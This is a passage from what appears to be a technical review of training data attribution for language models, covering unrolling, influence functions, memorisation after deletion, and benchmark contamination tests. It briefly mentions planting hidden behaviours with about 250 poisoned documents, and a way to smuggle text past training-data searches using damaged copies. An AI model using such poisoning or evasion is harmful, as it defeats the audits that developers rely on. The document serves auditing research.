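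The backward pass needs the parameters from every step, in reverse order. *GUILD* (2026), which applies MAGIC to training robots, describes how the method rebuilds them by rerunning training from saved checkpoints. Ilyas and Engstrom also require training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in a document's weight should roughly double the change in behavior. Many standard training recipes fail this condition. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but then the method can't measure the influence of the documents in those steps.

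Ilyas and Engstrom tested the scores with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which researchers compute as follows:

1. Choose many random subsets of the training data, all the same size.
2. Retrain the model once without each subset and record the behavior measure.
3. Predict each result by adding up the scores of the removed documents.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the results.

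An LDS of 1 means the predictions rank the retrained models in exactly the right order, and 0 means they do no better than chance. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets from the training data of ResNet-9, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, on instructions and their answers, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, while the earlier methods' predictions were not of the right order of magnitude.

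The predictions were worse when the subsets contained 20% of the data, because a straight-line estimate becomes less accurate as the change grows. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where the LDS was 0.91 after removing 1% of the data and 0.78 after removing 5%. For a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories, the LDS was above 0.99 in both cases.

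All these tests removed subsets rather than single documents, and even 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images. Chen and colleagues show that if the effects of documents simply add up, the LDS is approximately the correlation between the estimated scores and the true effects over the whole training set. A high LDS therefore means the scores are mostly right, especially the large ones. But an LDS of 0.96 leaves about 8% of the variation between subsets unexplained, and a typical image accounts for only about 0.002% of the total variation, so the score for any particular image could be badly wrong without visibly lowering the LDS. Removing one image is a much smaller change than removing 500, though, so the straight-line approximation should be more accurate for it.

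### Tests that removed one example

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested single examples by removing one from one training step, keeping the rest of the run the same, and measuring how much the final loss on a validation example changed. When a model sees a document only once, as it may in pretraining, this change is the document's leave-one-out effect in that run.

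Deng and colleagues found that earlier unrolling methods assumed plain gradient descent, while developers usually train language models with AdamW. AdamW adjusts each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients, so a document also affects later steps through those averages. The table compares versions of unrolling with and without this effect. Its values are rank correlations between the predicted and actual effects of single examples.

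| Model and training | Learning rate | Unrolling for AdamW | Unrolling for plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 0.00005 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | 0.000002 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

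The learning rate is the step size η. Larger steps made the predictions worse. In tests on small image networks, the predictions also got worse the longer training continued after the removal, because each step adds a little error. For examples used near the end of those runs, the predicted order within a batch was almost perfect.

The GPT-2 results are the best evidence so far that unrolling can estimate the effects of single examples in a language model. A correlation of 0.84 is good enough to choose which examples to test by retraining, but at 0.28 the ranking is a poor guide even for that. Deng and colleagues did not test MAGIC, whose exact derivative might do better.

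### Cost, and the trouble with long runs

To use MAGIC, an auditor needs the initial parameters, the exact order of the data, the optimizer's settings and enough computing power to repeat the run. Outside auditors rarely have all of these. Each behavior also requires its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. At that ratio, attributing one behavior of Olmo 3, an open model that cost about $2.75 million to train, would cost roughly $8 million to $14 million.

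One pass can cover an average over many prompts because derivatives add up, so the average log-probability of 1,000 harmful replies takes one pass, the same as for a single reply. The rate of misaligned replies is harder to use, because counting replies as misaligned or not gives no derivative. Scoring many behaviors separately takes a lot of compute, and the known shortcuts lose much of the accuracy. When Chen and colleagues estimated scores for 500 test images from 50 passes, the LDS fell from 0.91 to 0.34, and with 100 passes it was 0.45.

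Nobody appears to have applied MAGIC to the complete pretraining of a large language model, although Heo and colleagues ran influence functions on a finished model with 32 billion parameters. The closest attempt, *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026), trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. It scored blocks of 512 tokens by their effect on the loss for a kind of arithmetic problem the models had not seen, but it failed for the full run.

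For the 86-million-parameter model, the gradient that MAGIC carries backward grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.5% would multiply the gradient by about 10⁶⁶, while the largest value a 32-bit number can ordinarily hold is about 3 × 10³⁸, so the scores for 44.7% of the blocks overflowed. Limiting the size of the gradient kept the scores finite, but their LDS was 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another. With 12 subsets per run, Lee and colleagues could not distinguish these results from chance.

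The method worked well over short stretches. Lee and colleagues started from four checkpoints of the larger model, trained for another 100 steps from each, and attributed only those steps. The median LDS was 0.86 in the stretch where the model began to solve the problems, and at least 0.99 in the other three. In the smaller model, lengthening the stretch to 400 steps lowered the LDS to −0.08, but the batches were also smaller, so the length may not be the only cause.

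These results make unrolling more promising for a short fine-tuning stage than for pretraining. If fine-tuning on a few thousand examples made a model misaligned, a developer with the full training record could score every example for its effect on the harmful replies. No comparable method for pretraining documents has passed a retraining test over a whole run.

### What randomness does to the measurement

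Two models trained on the same data usually differ, because developers choose the initial parameters and the data order at random. This training noise limits how well any method can predict the result of retraining. Ilyas and Engstrom express the limit as a sum. Let f be the behavior of a model after retraining on some dataset, and f̂ the prediction. The average squared error is

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²].

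The first part depends on how far the prediction is from the average outcome, and a better method can reduce it. The second part is the variance between runs on the same data, and no method that uses only the dataset can reduce it. MAGIC avoids this second part by fixing the random choices, so each dataset has only one possible outcome.

The comparison between 0.96 and 0.25 somewhat favors MAGIC, because the earlier methods were meant to predict the average outcome over many runs, and Ilyas and Engstrom tested them on the outcome of one run. The specification mismatch that Li and colleagues described explains part of the gap, but it can hardly explain predictions with the wrong order of magnitude.

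Noise matters most for single documents because their effects are small. Suppose that removing a document raises the average log-probability of an answer by 0.01, while that log-probability varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 across models trained on identical data. To make the difference twice its standard error, we would need about 800 independent runs with the document and 800 without it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues write, "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy." On their view, a low correlation with leave-one-out retraining doesn't prove that influence functions are wrong, since the measured effects may be mostly noise. Noise could explain part of the weak correlation in the *LoRIF* experiment, even though that experiment averaged over many runs.

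### When a document changes the spread

The average can also hide an important effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose distributional attribution, which estimates how removing a document would change the distribution of models that training could produce. They compare the distributions with and without the document by their means, their variances or their Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outcomes in one distribution would have to shift to reproduce the other.

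Mlodozeniec and colleagues demonstrate the idea with a small network that fits a curve to a set of points. Removing one particular point shifts the average prediction at a test position the most. Removing its neighbor shifts the average only modestly but greatly widens the spread, so some retrained models make very different predictions. A ranking by average effect would put the first point at the top but could miss its neighbor. They also used influence functions to choose handwritten digits whose removal would reduce the variance between runs without moving the mean much. Retraining confirmed the prediction, though this test removed a set of examples rather than a single one.

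The spread between training runs could matter a great deal for safety. For example, every model trained on a dataset might give misaligned replies 2% of the time, while if a certain document were removed, 49 models in 50 would never give them and one always would. The average rate would still be 2%, so the document's average effect would be zero, but a developer who trains only one model would care very much about the difference. Nobody has yet shown a single document changing the spread this way in a large language model.

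### This model or the next one

An auditor who asks why a deployed model gave a harmful reply needs to know what a document did to that model. The average effect over other possible runs can't show this, because the document may have mattered only in combination with a particular starting point and data order. MAGIC estimates the effect in a single run where its calculation is stable. A developer deciding whether to keep the document in the next model's training data needs the average effect, and preferably the spread across runs too. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging accurate single-run predictions over many seeds would give the average effect, with many times the computation, but that no one can recover the single-run effect from the average.

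A text's influence in one training run can be almost unrelated to its influence in another. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers and compared the rankings. The correlations were between −0.01 and 0.09, although each ranking had predicted the effects of retraining well within its own run.

Patterns in the type of data did carry over. Worked solutions and simple arithmetic facts were consistently more common than expected among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue on similar grounds that a ranking of documents is useful only for the run that produced it. They recommend using the ranking to find a property that the influential documents share, then testing whether that property matters in new data. A developer trying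 to keep a misaligned behavior out of the next model may therefore achieve little by deleting the top-ranked documents from the old run, and would do better to find out what kind of documents they are and filter out that kind.

### Small models as stand-ins

Attribution would take much less computation if developers could run it on a small model and apply the results to a large one. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of several sizes on ten datasets. The losses of models with 57 million parameters generally rose and fell with those of models with 760 million, although training the small models took 175 times less computation. The match was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering tests, especially for the smallest models.

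That experiment changed the whole training dataset, so it has little bearing on single documents. Khaddaj and colleagues tested scores for individual training examples only in image classifiers. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, scores from networks up to 1,000 times smaller than the largest network predicted its behavior with an LDS of 0.19, compared with 0.21 for scores from the largest network itself. These values are close, but neither set of scores was accurate, and two poor estimates can have similar LDS values without ranking the same examples highly.

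The evidence from language models is less encouraging for single documents, since the sequences that Grosse and colleagues found most influential differed in kind between their smallest and largest models. Small models have been more useful for choosing large amounts of text. Matlin and colleagues describe work by Coalson and colleagues, who used a model with 160 million parameters to find tokens that contributed to toxic output. Penalizing about 2% of the tokens during pretraining reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to 1 billion parameters, and the tokens chosen using the small model also worked for the larger ones. A developer could reasonably use a small model to decide which kinds of text to filter, but would need evidence from the large model before attributing that model's behavior to a particular document.

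## When many documents teach the same thing

Predicting the effect of removing many documents at once requires estimating their joint effect, because adding up their leave-one-out effects can give the wrong answer. For example, the mean of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 8 is 5.6. Removing one 8 lowers the mean by 0.6, to 5, but removing both lowers it by 1.6, to 4, which is more than twice as much. When only one 8 is removed, the other still raises the mean, so the change shows only part of their joint effect.

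Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, derive a formula for this effect in linear regression, of which the mean is the simplest case. If the data contain c copies of an example, removing all of them changes the prediction

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times as much as removing one. Here h is the example's leverage, which measures how strongly the model's prediction for that example depends on the example's own value. In a mean of five numbers, each has a leverage of 1/5, and the formula gives 2 × 0.8 / 0.6, or about 2.67, which matches 1.6 / 0.6.

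In a mean of a million numbers, each number has tiny leverage, so removing two copies of a number has almost exactly twice the effect of removing one. But leverage is high when few other examples carry the same information. Suppose ten copies of an example provide nearly everything a regression model learns about some question, and each has a leverage of 0.099. Removing all ten then has 901 times the effect of removing one. For c copies, this ratio grows without limit as the leverage of each copy approaches 1/c.

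Neural networks can show a more extreme version of this pattern, although they don't follow the formula exactly. For example, a behavior might appear only if the training data include at least 200 of 250 similar documents. Removing any one of them leaves 249, so every leave-one-out effect is zero. Removing 50 still changes nothing, but removing 51 eliminates the behavior. The 250 documents together produce the whole behavior, even though their individual effects add up to zero. Real behaviors probably fade more gradually, but 250 is a realistic number, since researchers have planted hidden behaviors in language models with that many poisoned documents.

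Retraining on random subsets could miss the influence of these documents too. Removing a random 1% of the training data, as in the main tests of MAGIC, would take out two or three of the 250. Every retrained model would still show the behavior, so a method that gave all 250 documents a score of zero would predict every result correctly. Removing a random 20% would take out about 50 of them, and nearly half of the retrained models would lose the behavior.

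### Finding the most influential set

An auditor could instead look for the set of k documents whose joint removal changes the behavior most. Trying every set is impossible, because even 1,000 documents contain about 2.6 × 10²³ different sets of ten. The usual shortcut is to score each document separately and take the k highest. Hu and colleagues prove that this can fail in linear regression even when every individual score is exact. In one of their examples, the two points with the largest individual effects form one cluster, but removing a different cluster of two points changes the prediction more. This happens because the points in the second cluster have higher leverage, and each masks the other's influence when only one is removed.

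A better procedure removes the most influential example, refits the model, recalculates all the scores and repeats. In all of Hu and colleagues' tests, which covered a linear regression, a logistic regression and a small neural network, the sets it found were more influential than those found by the one-pass ranking. It requires a new fit for every example removed, which rules it out for pretraining. It still fails when the most influential set doesn't contain the most influential single example. For the 250 documents, it couldn't choose which to remove first, because removing any one of them has no effect.

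Another approach is to add the missing interactions to the influence function. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, estimate the effect of removing a set of documents as

(1/N) ∇Bᵀu + (1/2N²) uᵀH_B u,

where u adds up H⁻¹∇L(z) over the documents in the set and H_B is the matrix of second derivatives of the behavior measure B. The first term is the ordinary sum of influence estimates. The second contains a contribution from every pair of documents, and this contribution is positive when both push the model in directions that affect the behavior similarly.

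The earlier example of guessing 5 from the mean of 2, 4, 6 and 8 shows what the second term adds. Removing either the 2 or the 8 raises the squared error from 0 to 1, an effect the ordinary influence function missed. Removing both leaves the mean at 5 and the error at 0. The new formula gives 0.56 for either number alone and 0 for the pair, so it captures both the individual effects and their cancellation.

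This correction doesn't help with the duplicated 8s. If the behavior measure is the guess itself, its second derivative is zero and the second term vanishes. The formula then predicts that removing both 8s will lower the mean by 0.96, but the actual drop is 1.6. An older correction by Basu, You and Feizi expands the response of the parameters instead of the behavior measure, and it predicts a drop of 1.34. But it was unstable in Heo, Yun and colleagues' tests.

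They compared the estimates with the results of retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, using groups of similar examples, which are the hardest case. Their formula had the highest rank correlation with the true effects in all six, and in one case its correlation was 0.67 higher than that of the ordinary sum. The largest of these models was ResNet-9, so nobody knows whether the formula predicts group effects in language models.

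For language models, the only evidence is indirect and comes from data selection. Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 13,534 examples chosen from about 270,000. The model averaged 57.3 on seven tests when they chose the examples with the highest ordinary influence scores, and 63.0 when they chose at random. Penalizing examples that overlapped with those already chosen raised the average to 66.9. The top of an influence ranking seems to contain many examples that teach the same thing, so an auditor who reads only the top ten may find the same lesson in all of them.

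### Removing every sentence with a pattern or a fact

If the auditor already suspects what kind of text is responsible, the direct test is to remove all of it. Sindlinger and colleagues did this for four grammatical patterns and for several hundred facts. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, mostly from a collection of public-domain and freely licensed text. For each target, they trained two models from the same initial parameters, one on all the text and one without the sentences that contained the target. They also checked whether influence functions could find those sentences.

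The grammar test checked whether a model gave a higher probability to the correct sentence in a pair, so guessing would score 50%. Removing the training sentences that contained a pattern lowered accuracy to chance or below for three of the four patterns in models trained on 1.3 billion and 5.6 billion tokens. The clearest case was words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative, as in "I'm not playing anymore". With 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy on these fell from 86% to 54%.

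For question word order, the score fell from 58.7% to 44.5%, but the full model had barely learned this pattern. With 1.3 billion tokens, even the full model scored below chance, at 39.3%. The exception was the pattern in "There are few cars", which the models learned easily. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some sentences with this pattern.

Facts were much harder to remove. The team tested facts whose two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, appeared together at least ten times in the corpus. For each fact the full model knew, they removed all sentences they could find that named both entities. They also removed sentences that named only one if that entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points, from 18.8%, in the model trained on the mixed collection, and by 3.2 points, from 20.5%, in a model trained on Wikipedia.

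These small net losses combine larger losses and gains. The Wikipedia model answered correctly on roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts tested. The filtered model got 261 of those wrong but got about 160 others right that the Wikipedia model had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to the removal of competing answers. For instance, once the sentences about Warsaw are gone, the model can correctly give Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. Some of the changes may also be training noise, because the team trained each model only once, with the data in a different order. Even so, the filtered model got about 60% of the original 660 facts right, although nearly every sentence that could have stated them had been removed.

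The team then tested the influence scores on only the items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, since the removed sentences had probably made the difference there. It ranked sentences by how much more they favored the correct answer than an incorrect one, and counted how many of the top ten carried the target. It also ran BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight.

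| Target | Correct and incorrect example | Highest share of top ten with the target | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | lower |
| Question word order | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | up to 51% | about the same |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | up to 51% | lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
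| Facts, mixed collection | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 26% | lower |

Keyword search did perfectly on reflexive pronouns, presumably because the two sentences differ only in a word like "himself". The same property hurts it on facts, because the two sentences about Paris differ only in the country and the search favors any sentence that mentions France. It did much better on facts when the team ranked sentences by the correct answer alone. This is also closer to what an auditor could do, since an auditor rarely has a matching incorrect answer. Influence functions did poorly on reflexives and words that need a negative when the team left out the incorrect sentence.

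The sentences without the target were often relevant in another way. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" can support "the boy hurt himself", because both link a masculine pronoun to "boy". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ten results from one influence method named just one of the two entities, and only 19% named both. A model that often reads about France may favor "France" as an answer to any question about countries. Other results look like products of the method. About 22% were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which the team attributes to dividing each gradient by its magnitude. This gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very short text.

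The models were small and shared one architecture, and the team searched a sample of about 5 million sentences rather than the whole corpus. The team also never retrained a model without the top-ranked sentences that lacked the target, so it could not show whether those sentences had contributed to the behavior.

### Grammar learned from indirect evidence

Dai, Zhou and colleagues ran that missing test for grammar in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they set aside all the sentences that a hand-written filter identified as containing it, then removed the 60,000 remaining sentences with the highest influence scores. They retrained with the same initial parameters and data order, and tested the new model on sentence pairs that had not been used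 in the scoring.

For all 15 patterns and all five models, accuracy fell further than it did after removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences chosen by keyword search lowered accuracy less, so shared vocabulary doesn't explain the result. The effect was also specific to the pattern, since removing its own indirect evidence lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 for removing another pattern's.

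Five patterns appeared in enough sentences to test direct evidence too, and removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern also did less damage. Direct evidence may still matter, because many sentences with the pattern remained in the data and could have compensated for those removed. But indirect evidence made up at least 65% of the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences for every pattern, so a filter that removes only examples of a pattern leaves most of the influential text in place.

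The two grammar studies seem to conflict on how much a model depends on direct examples, since removing them reduced performance to chance on several of the patterns Sindlinger and colleagues tested. The choice of patterns probably explains much of the difference. Sindlinger and colleagues deliberately picked patterns that rely on a few particular words or a rare type of sentence, and these are harder to learn from other text. A developer can't know in advance which kind of pattern a misaligned behavior will resemble.

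These groups are also large. A loss of 12 points from removing 60,000 sentences averages 0.0002 points per sentence, which is far too small to measure by removing one. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the scores identify a set of sentences that matters, but almost no evidence about any individual sentence in it.

### Stating a fact and teaching it

Larger models show a similar gap between the documents that state a fact and those with the highest influence scores. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched all 365 million passages used to train an 8-billion-parameter model. For each of 5,415 facts, they retrieved ten passages with keyword search and ten with TrackStar, an influence method that Sindlinger and colleagues also tested.

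Keyword search was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, placing at least one in the top ten for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5%. To measure influence, Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. Passages from TrackStar raised that probability by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for passages from keyword search. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, even sentences labeled as stating the fact had less effect than the ones TrackStar chose.

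Many of TrackStar's passages supported an answer without stating it. For a question about the native language of a man with a Dutch name, one such passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. Others repeated the answer or shared a first name with the person in the question. A few had no visible connection to the question. When the question was which city Cadillac was founded in, the top passage was a page about a podcast on comics and gaming.

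The model may still have learned the facts from the passages that state them. One extra training step measures what a passage adds to a finished model. If the model has already learned a fact from hundreds of passages, one more statement of it will change the model little, even if those passages were the only reason the model knew it. Chang and colleagues mention such saturation as a possible reason they found fewer fact-stating passages for the most common facts. Li and colleagues' comparison of a single training step with re-optimization also points to saturation. A test that removed the passages would answer the auditor's question better, but it would require retraining the model.

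Reasoning depends even less on documents that contain the answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) calculated the influence of 5 million pretraining documents on two models. While the answers to factual questions often appeared in the 500 most influential documents, the answers to simple mathematical problems appeared there in 7.4% of cases for the smaller model and never for the larger one. Yet for 13 of 20 arithmetic problems, a partial search of the 5 million documents found answers to individual steps that were missing from the top 500.

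The influential documents showed how to solve that type of problem. For 20 questions about the slope of a line, documents with the slope formula or code to calculate the slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the questions used different numbers. For factual questions, there was mostly no such correlation.

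Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that their sample might have missed rare documents with a much larger influence, but they consider this unlikely for such basic arithmetic. They also didn't retrain either model without the pretraining documents they identified. If they are right, deleting one worked problem from the training data wouldn't stop the model from solving it, because thousands of other documents teach the same method. The same could be true of a harmful skill, such as writing deceptive messages, if the model learned it from many documents that each show a different deception.

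### Reproducing text after its removal

Word-for-word copying should be the easiest behavior to trace to a document. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing a passage from the training data stops a model from reproducing it. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, then gave it the first 25 tokens of each training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. It did for 151,598 passages. They deleted every exact copy of these 50-token passages, trained a new model from scratch and repeated the test.

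The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages word for word. The team checked a random selection of these against the original data and found near-copies every time. Copies that differed by a punctuation mark or a single word had escaped the filter, and the model could reconstruct the originals from them. Results were similar for models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the experiment with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, which completed 74.4% of the unseen passages word for word.

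A stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text sharing five consecutive tokens with a target passage, reduced the figure to about 1%. Most of what remained was predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. Near-copies therefore explain most of the original 40%. The other 60% stopped appearing once the exact copies were removed, but some of those passages might have disappeared anyway, since a second model trained on the original data would not reproduce exactly the same passages as the first.

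Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit this. They took recent texts that the models could not have seen and made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each, for example by replacing half the tokens at random. After fine-tuning on these versions, even a model with 500 million parameters could complete one of the original texts, although no version shared a long run of tokens with it. Searching the fine-tuning data for the text would find nothing, and deleting any one version would almost certainly make no difference.

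### What a text match can establish

Searching the training data for a model's exact words is fast and doesn't require any gradients. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for the OLMo family of open models, whose training data are public. It searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds per response, in four steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the response that appear word for word somewhere in the training data, using an index in which every position in the data is sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it.
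2. Keep the stretches that are longest and contain the rarest words.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Rank the documents with BM25, using the user's prompt and the model's response as the query.

The tool's developers chose exact matching because they expect matching documents to be influential, but they warn users not to treat a match as a cause of the output. In one of their examples, a model solving a competition problem calculates that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, and the tool finds the same line in the fine-tuning data. The match proves that the model could have copied the line. But Ruis and colleagues' results suggest that a model could learn the method from many other calculations and write the same line without having seen it.

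Exact matching can also miss the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace had trouble finding the origin of longer code snippets with renamed variables, because each new name interrupts the match. Keyword search tolerates such changes better, but it still measures resemblance. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 attribution methods on seven fine-tuned models and found that rankings based on shared words agreed only weakly with rankings based on gradients. An auditor should therefore expect the two kinds of method to produce different lists, though the disagreement doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

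Even a complete list of matches may be too long to act on. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) found fragments of the song "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents of a single midtraining corpus. The lyrics also appear in unlikely places, such as a Python file and a restaurant review, which also makes it hard to choose which documents to unlearn.

Deleting the document that states something may therefore not stop a model from learning it. If an auditor traces a harmful reply to a forum post with the same wording, the developer could delete the post, retrain and get the same reply, because the model had also learned it from quotations of the post, near-copies and other documents with the same attitude. The post may still have contributed, as one of 250 documents that together produced the behavior. A more informative test would remove every document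 of that kind, including those that only imply the message, and compare the retrained model with one trained without a random set of the same size. Dai, Zhou and colleagues could run this comparison because their models had 67 million parameters. For a large model, a developer could realistically run it only on the fine-tuning data or a late stage of pretraining.

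## Benchmark contamination: detecting exposure and measuring its effect

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to compare models. Benchmark contamination occurs when the questions or their answers get into a model's training data, where the model may learn to recall them and score well as a result. Researchers can study the influence of training documents directly by planting known questions in the data and using the test score to measure the model's behavior.

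Knowing that a text was in the training data doesn't establish whether it changed the model's score. Singh (2026) points out in *LeakScale* that a test question may appear in training without changing the model's answers, while a short association between a question and its answer may change them without leaving an obvious match in the text. Most research has focused on detecting exposure, but an auditor who wants to explain a behavior needs to know the effect of that exposure.

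### Searching the training data

Anyone who has the training data can look for the benchmark in it. The usual method is to cut each question into overlapping runs of a few words, called n-grams, and search for documents that share them. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on a family of compact language models, describes a current version of this method. The developers index the five-word runs in the benchmark questions, give rare runs more weight, and compare both question and answer with each pretraining document that shares enough of them. For the fine-tuning data, they also compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to find reworded questions. They count an embedding match only if the two texts test the same thing.

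A search for shared runs of words matches many unrelated texts if the minimum length is short, and misses lightly edited copies if it is long. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, searched 8.3 tebibytes of training data for shared runs of at least 40 words, and acknowledge that their search could have missed shorter overlaps and heavy paraphrases.

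Developers may also let leaked questions in accidentally. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, found that the neural networks developers use to select high-quality web pages tend to score leaked benchmark questions very highly. Keeping only the best-scoring pages could therefore raise the share of test questions in the training data.

### Testing the model's probabilities

Outsiders rarely have the training data, so they must guess from the model's outputs whether a text was in it. This is called membership inference. Training on a text makes its words more likely, so the simplest test is whether the model gives the text a high average log-probability. But an easily predicted text that the model never trained on can score higher than a difficult one that it trained on.

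Min-K% Prob, which Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, uses only the least likely tokens:

Min-K%(x) = (1/|E|) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

The sum runs over E, the K% of tokens in x with the lowest probabilities. Suppose a passage has ten tokens and K is 20, so E contains two. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, the score is (−4.61 − 3.91)/2, or −4.26. If training on the passage had raised those probabilities to 0.1 and 0.2, the score would be −1.96. Shi and colleagues reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few very unlikely words and that a text from the training data contains fewer. They reported a 7.4% improvement over earlier methods on WikiMIA, a test set they made from Wikipedia pages.

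Test sets of this kind are seriously flawed because they treat texts from before a model's training cutoff as members and newer texts as non-members, which lets a test succeed by recognizing recent topics. Banaei and colleagues cite work by Das and colleagues, who beat the published results on several such sets with classifiers that did not use the model. In 2024, Duan and colleagues found that existing tests often did barely better than guessing when members and non-members came from the same source, according to *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025).

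A stronger test compares the model with similar models that did not train on the text. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) works in three steps:

1. Train many reference models on random halves of a large pool of texts, so that about half of them train on any given text.
2. Record each reference model's loss on the text. This gives one distribution of losses for models that trained on the text and another for models that did not.
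3. Measure the target model's loss on the text, and divide its likelihood under the first distribution by its likelihood under the second.

A ratio above 1 is evidence that the text was in the training data, and a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way. The difference between the means of the two distributions is the text's average effect on its own loss. Their spread comes from training noise and from differences in the other texts used to train each reference model. If the effect is small compared with the spread, no threshold can reliably separate texts that were in the training data from texts that weren't. Training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one document can change the model, makes every such test less accurate.

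### How well the tests identify single documents

Hayes and colleagues wanted to know whether the earlier tests failed because they were weak or because single texts leave too little trace. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 50 million texts each, and used 128 reference models in each attack. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

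When models made one pass through the amount of data recommended for their size, the best AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The largest model had an AUC of 0.553. More reference models would not have helped much, since going from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%. Repeating the data raised the AUC for a model with 140 million parameters from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. The verdict on whether an individual text was in the training data was often unstable, and changing the order of the data could reverse it.

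Banaei and colleagues tested single exposures by repeating the official midtraining stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. They started from the same saved parameters and used the same 50 billion tokens in the same order, apart from the documents they inserted. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one document from each pair to insert. The official model, trained without either document in each pair, served as the comparison. The main results come from 4,832 pairs of unseen papers, Wikipedia pages and forum posts, where each inserted document appeared once in training.

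One exposure raised a document's log-probability relative to its partner by an average of 0.0221 per token, which makes each token about 2.2% more likely. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. But individual documents were hard to identify. At a threshold that would wrongly flag 1% of unseen documents, the comparison with the official run caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. Min-K% Prob, which uses no comparison model, had an AUC of 0.527.

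Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, more than 99 of every 100 flagged documents would be false alarms if only 2 in every 1,000 candidate documents had been in the training data.

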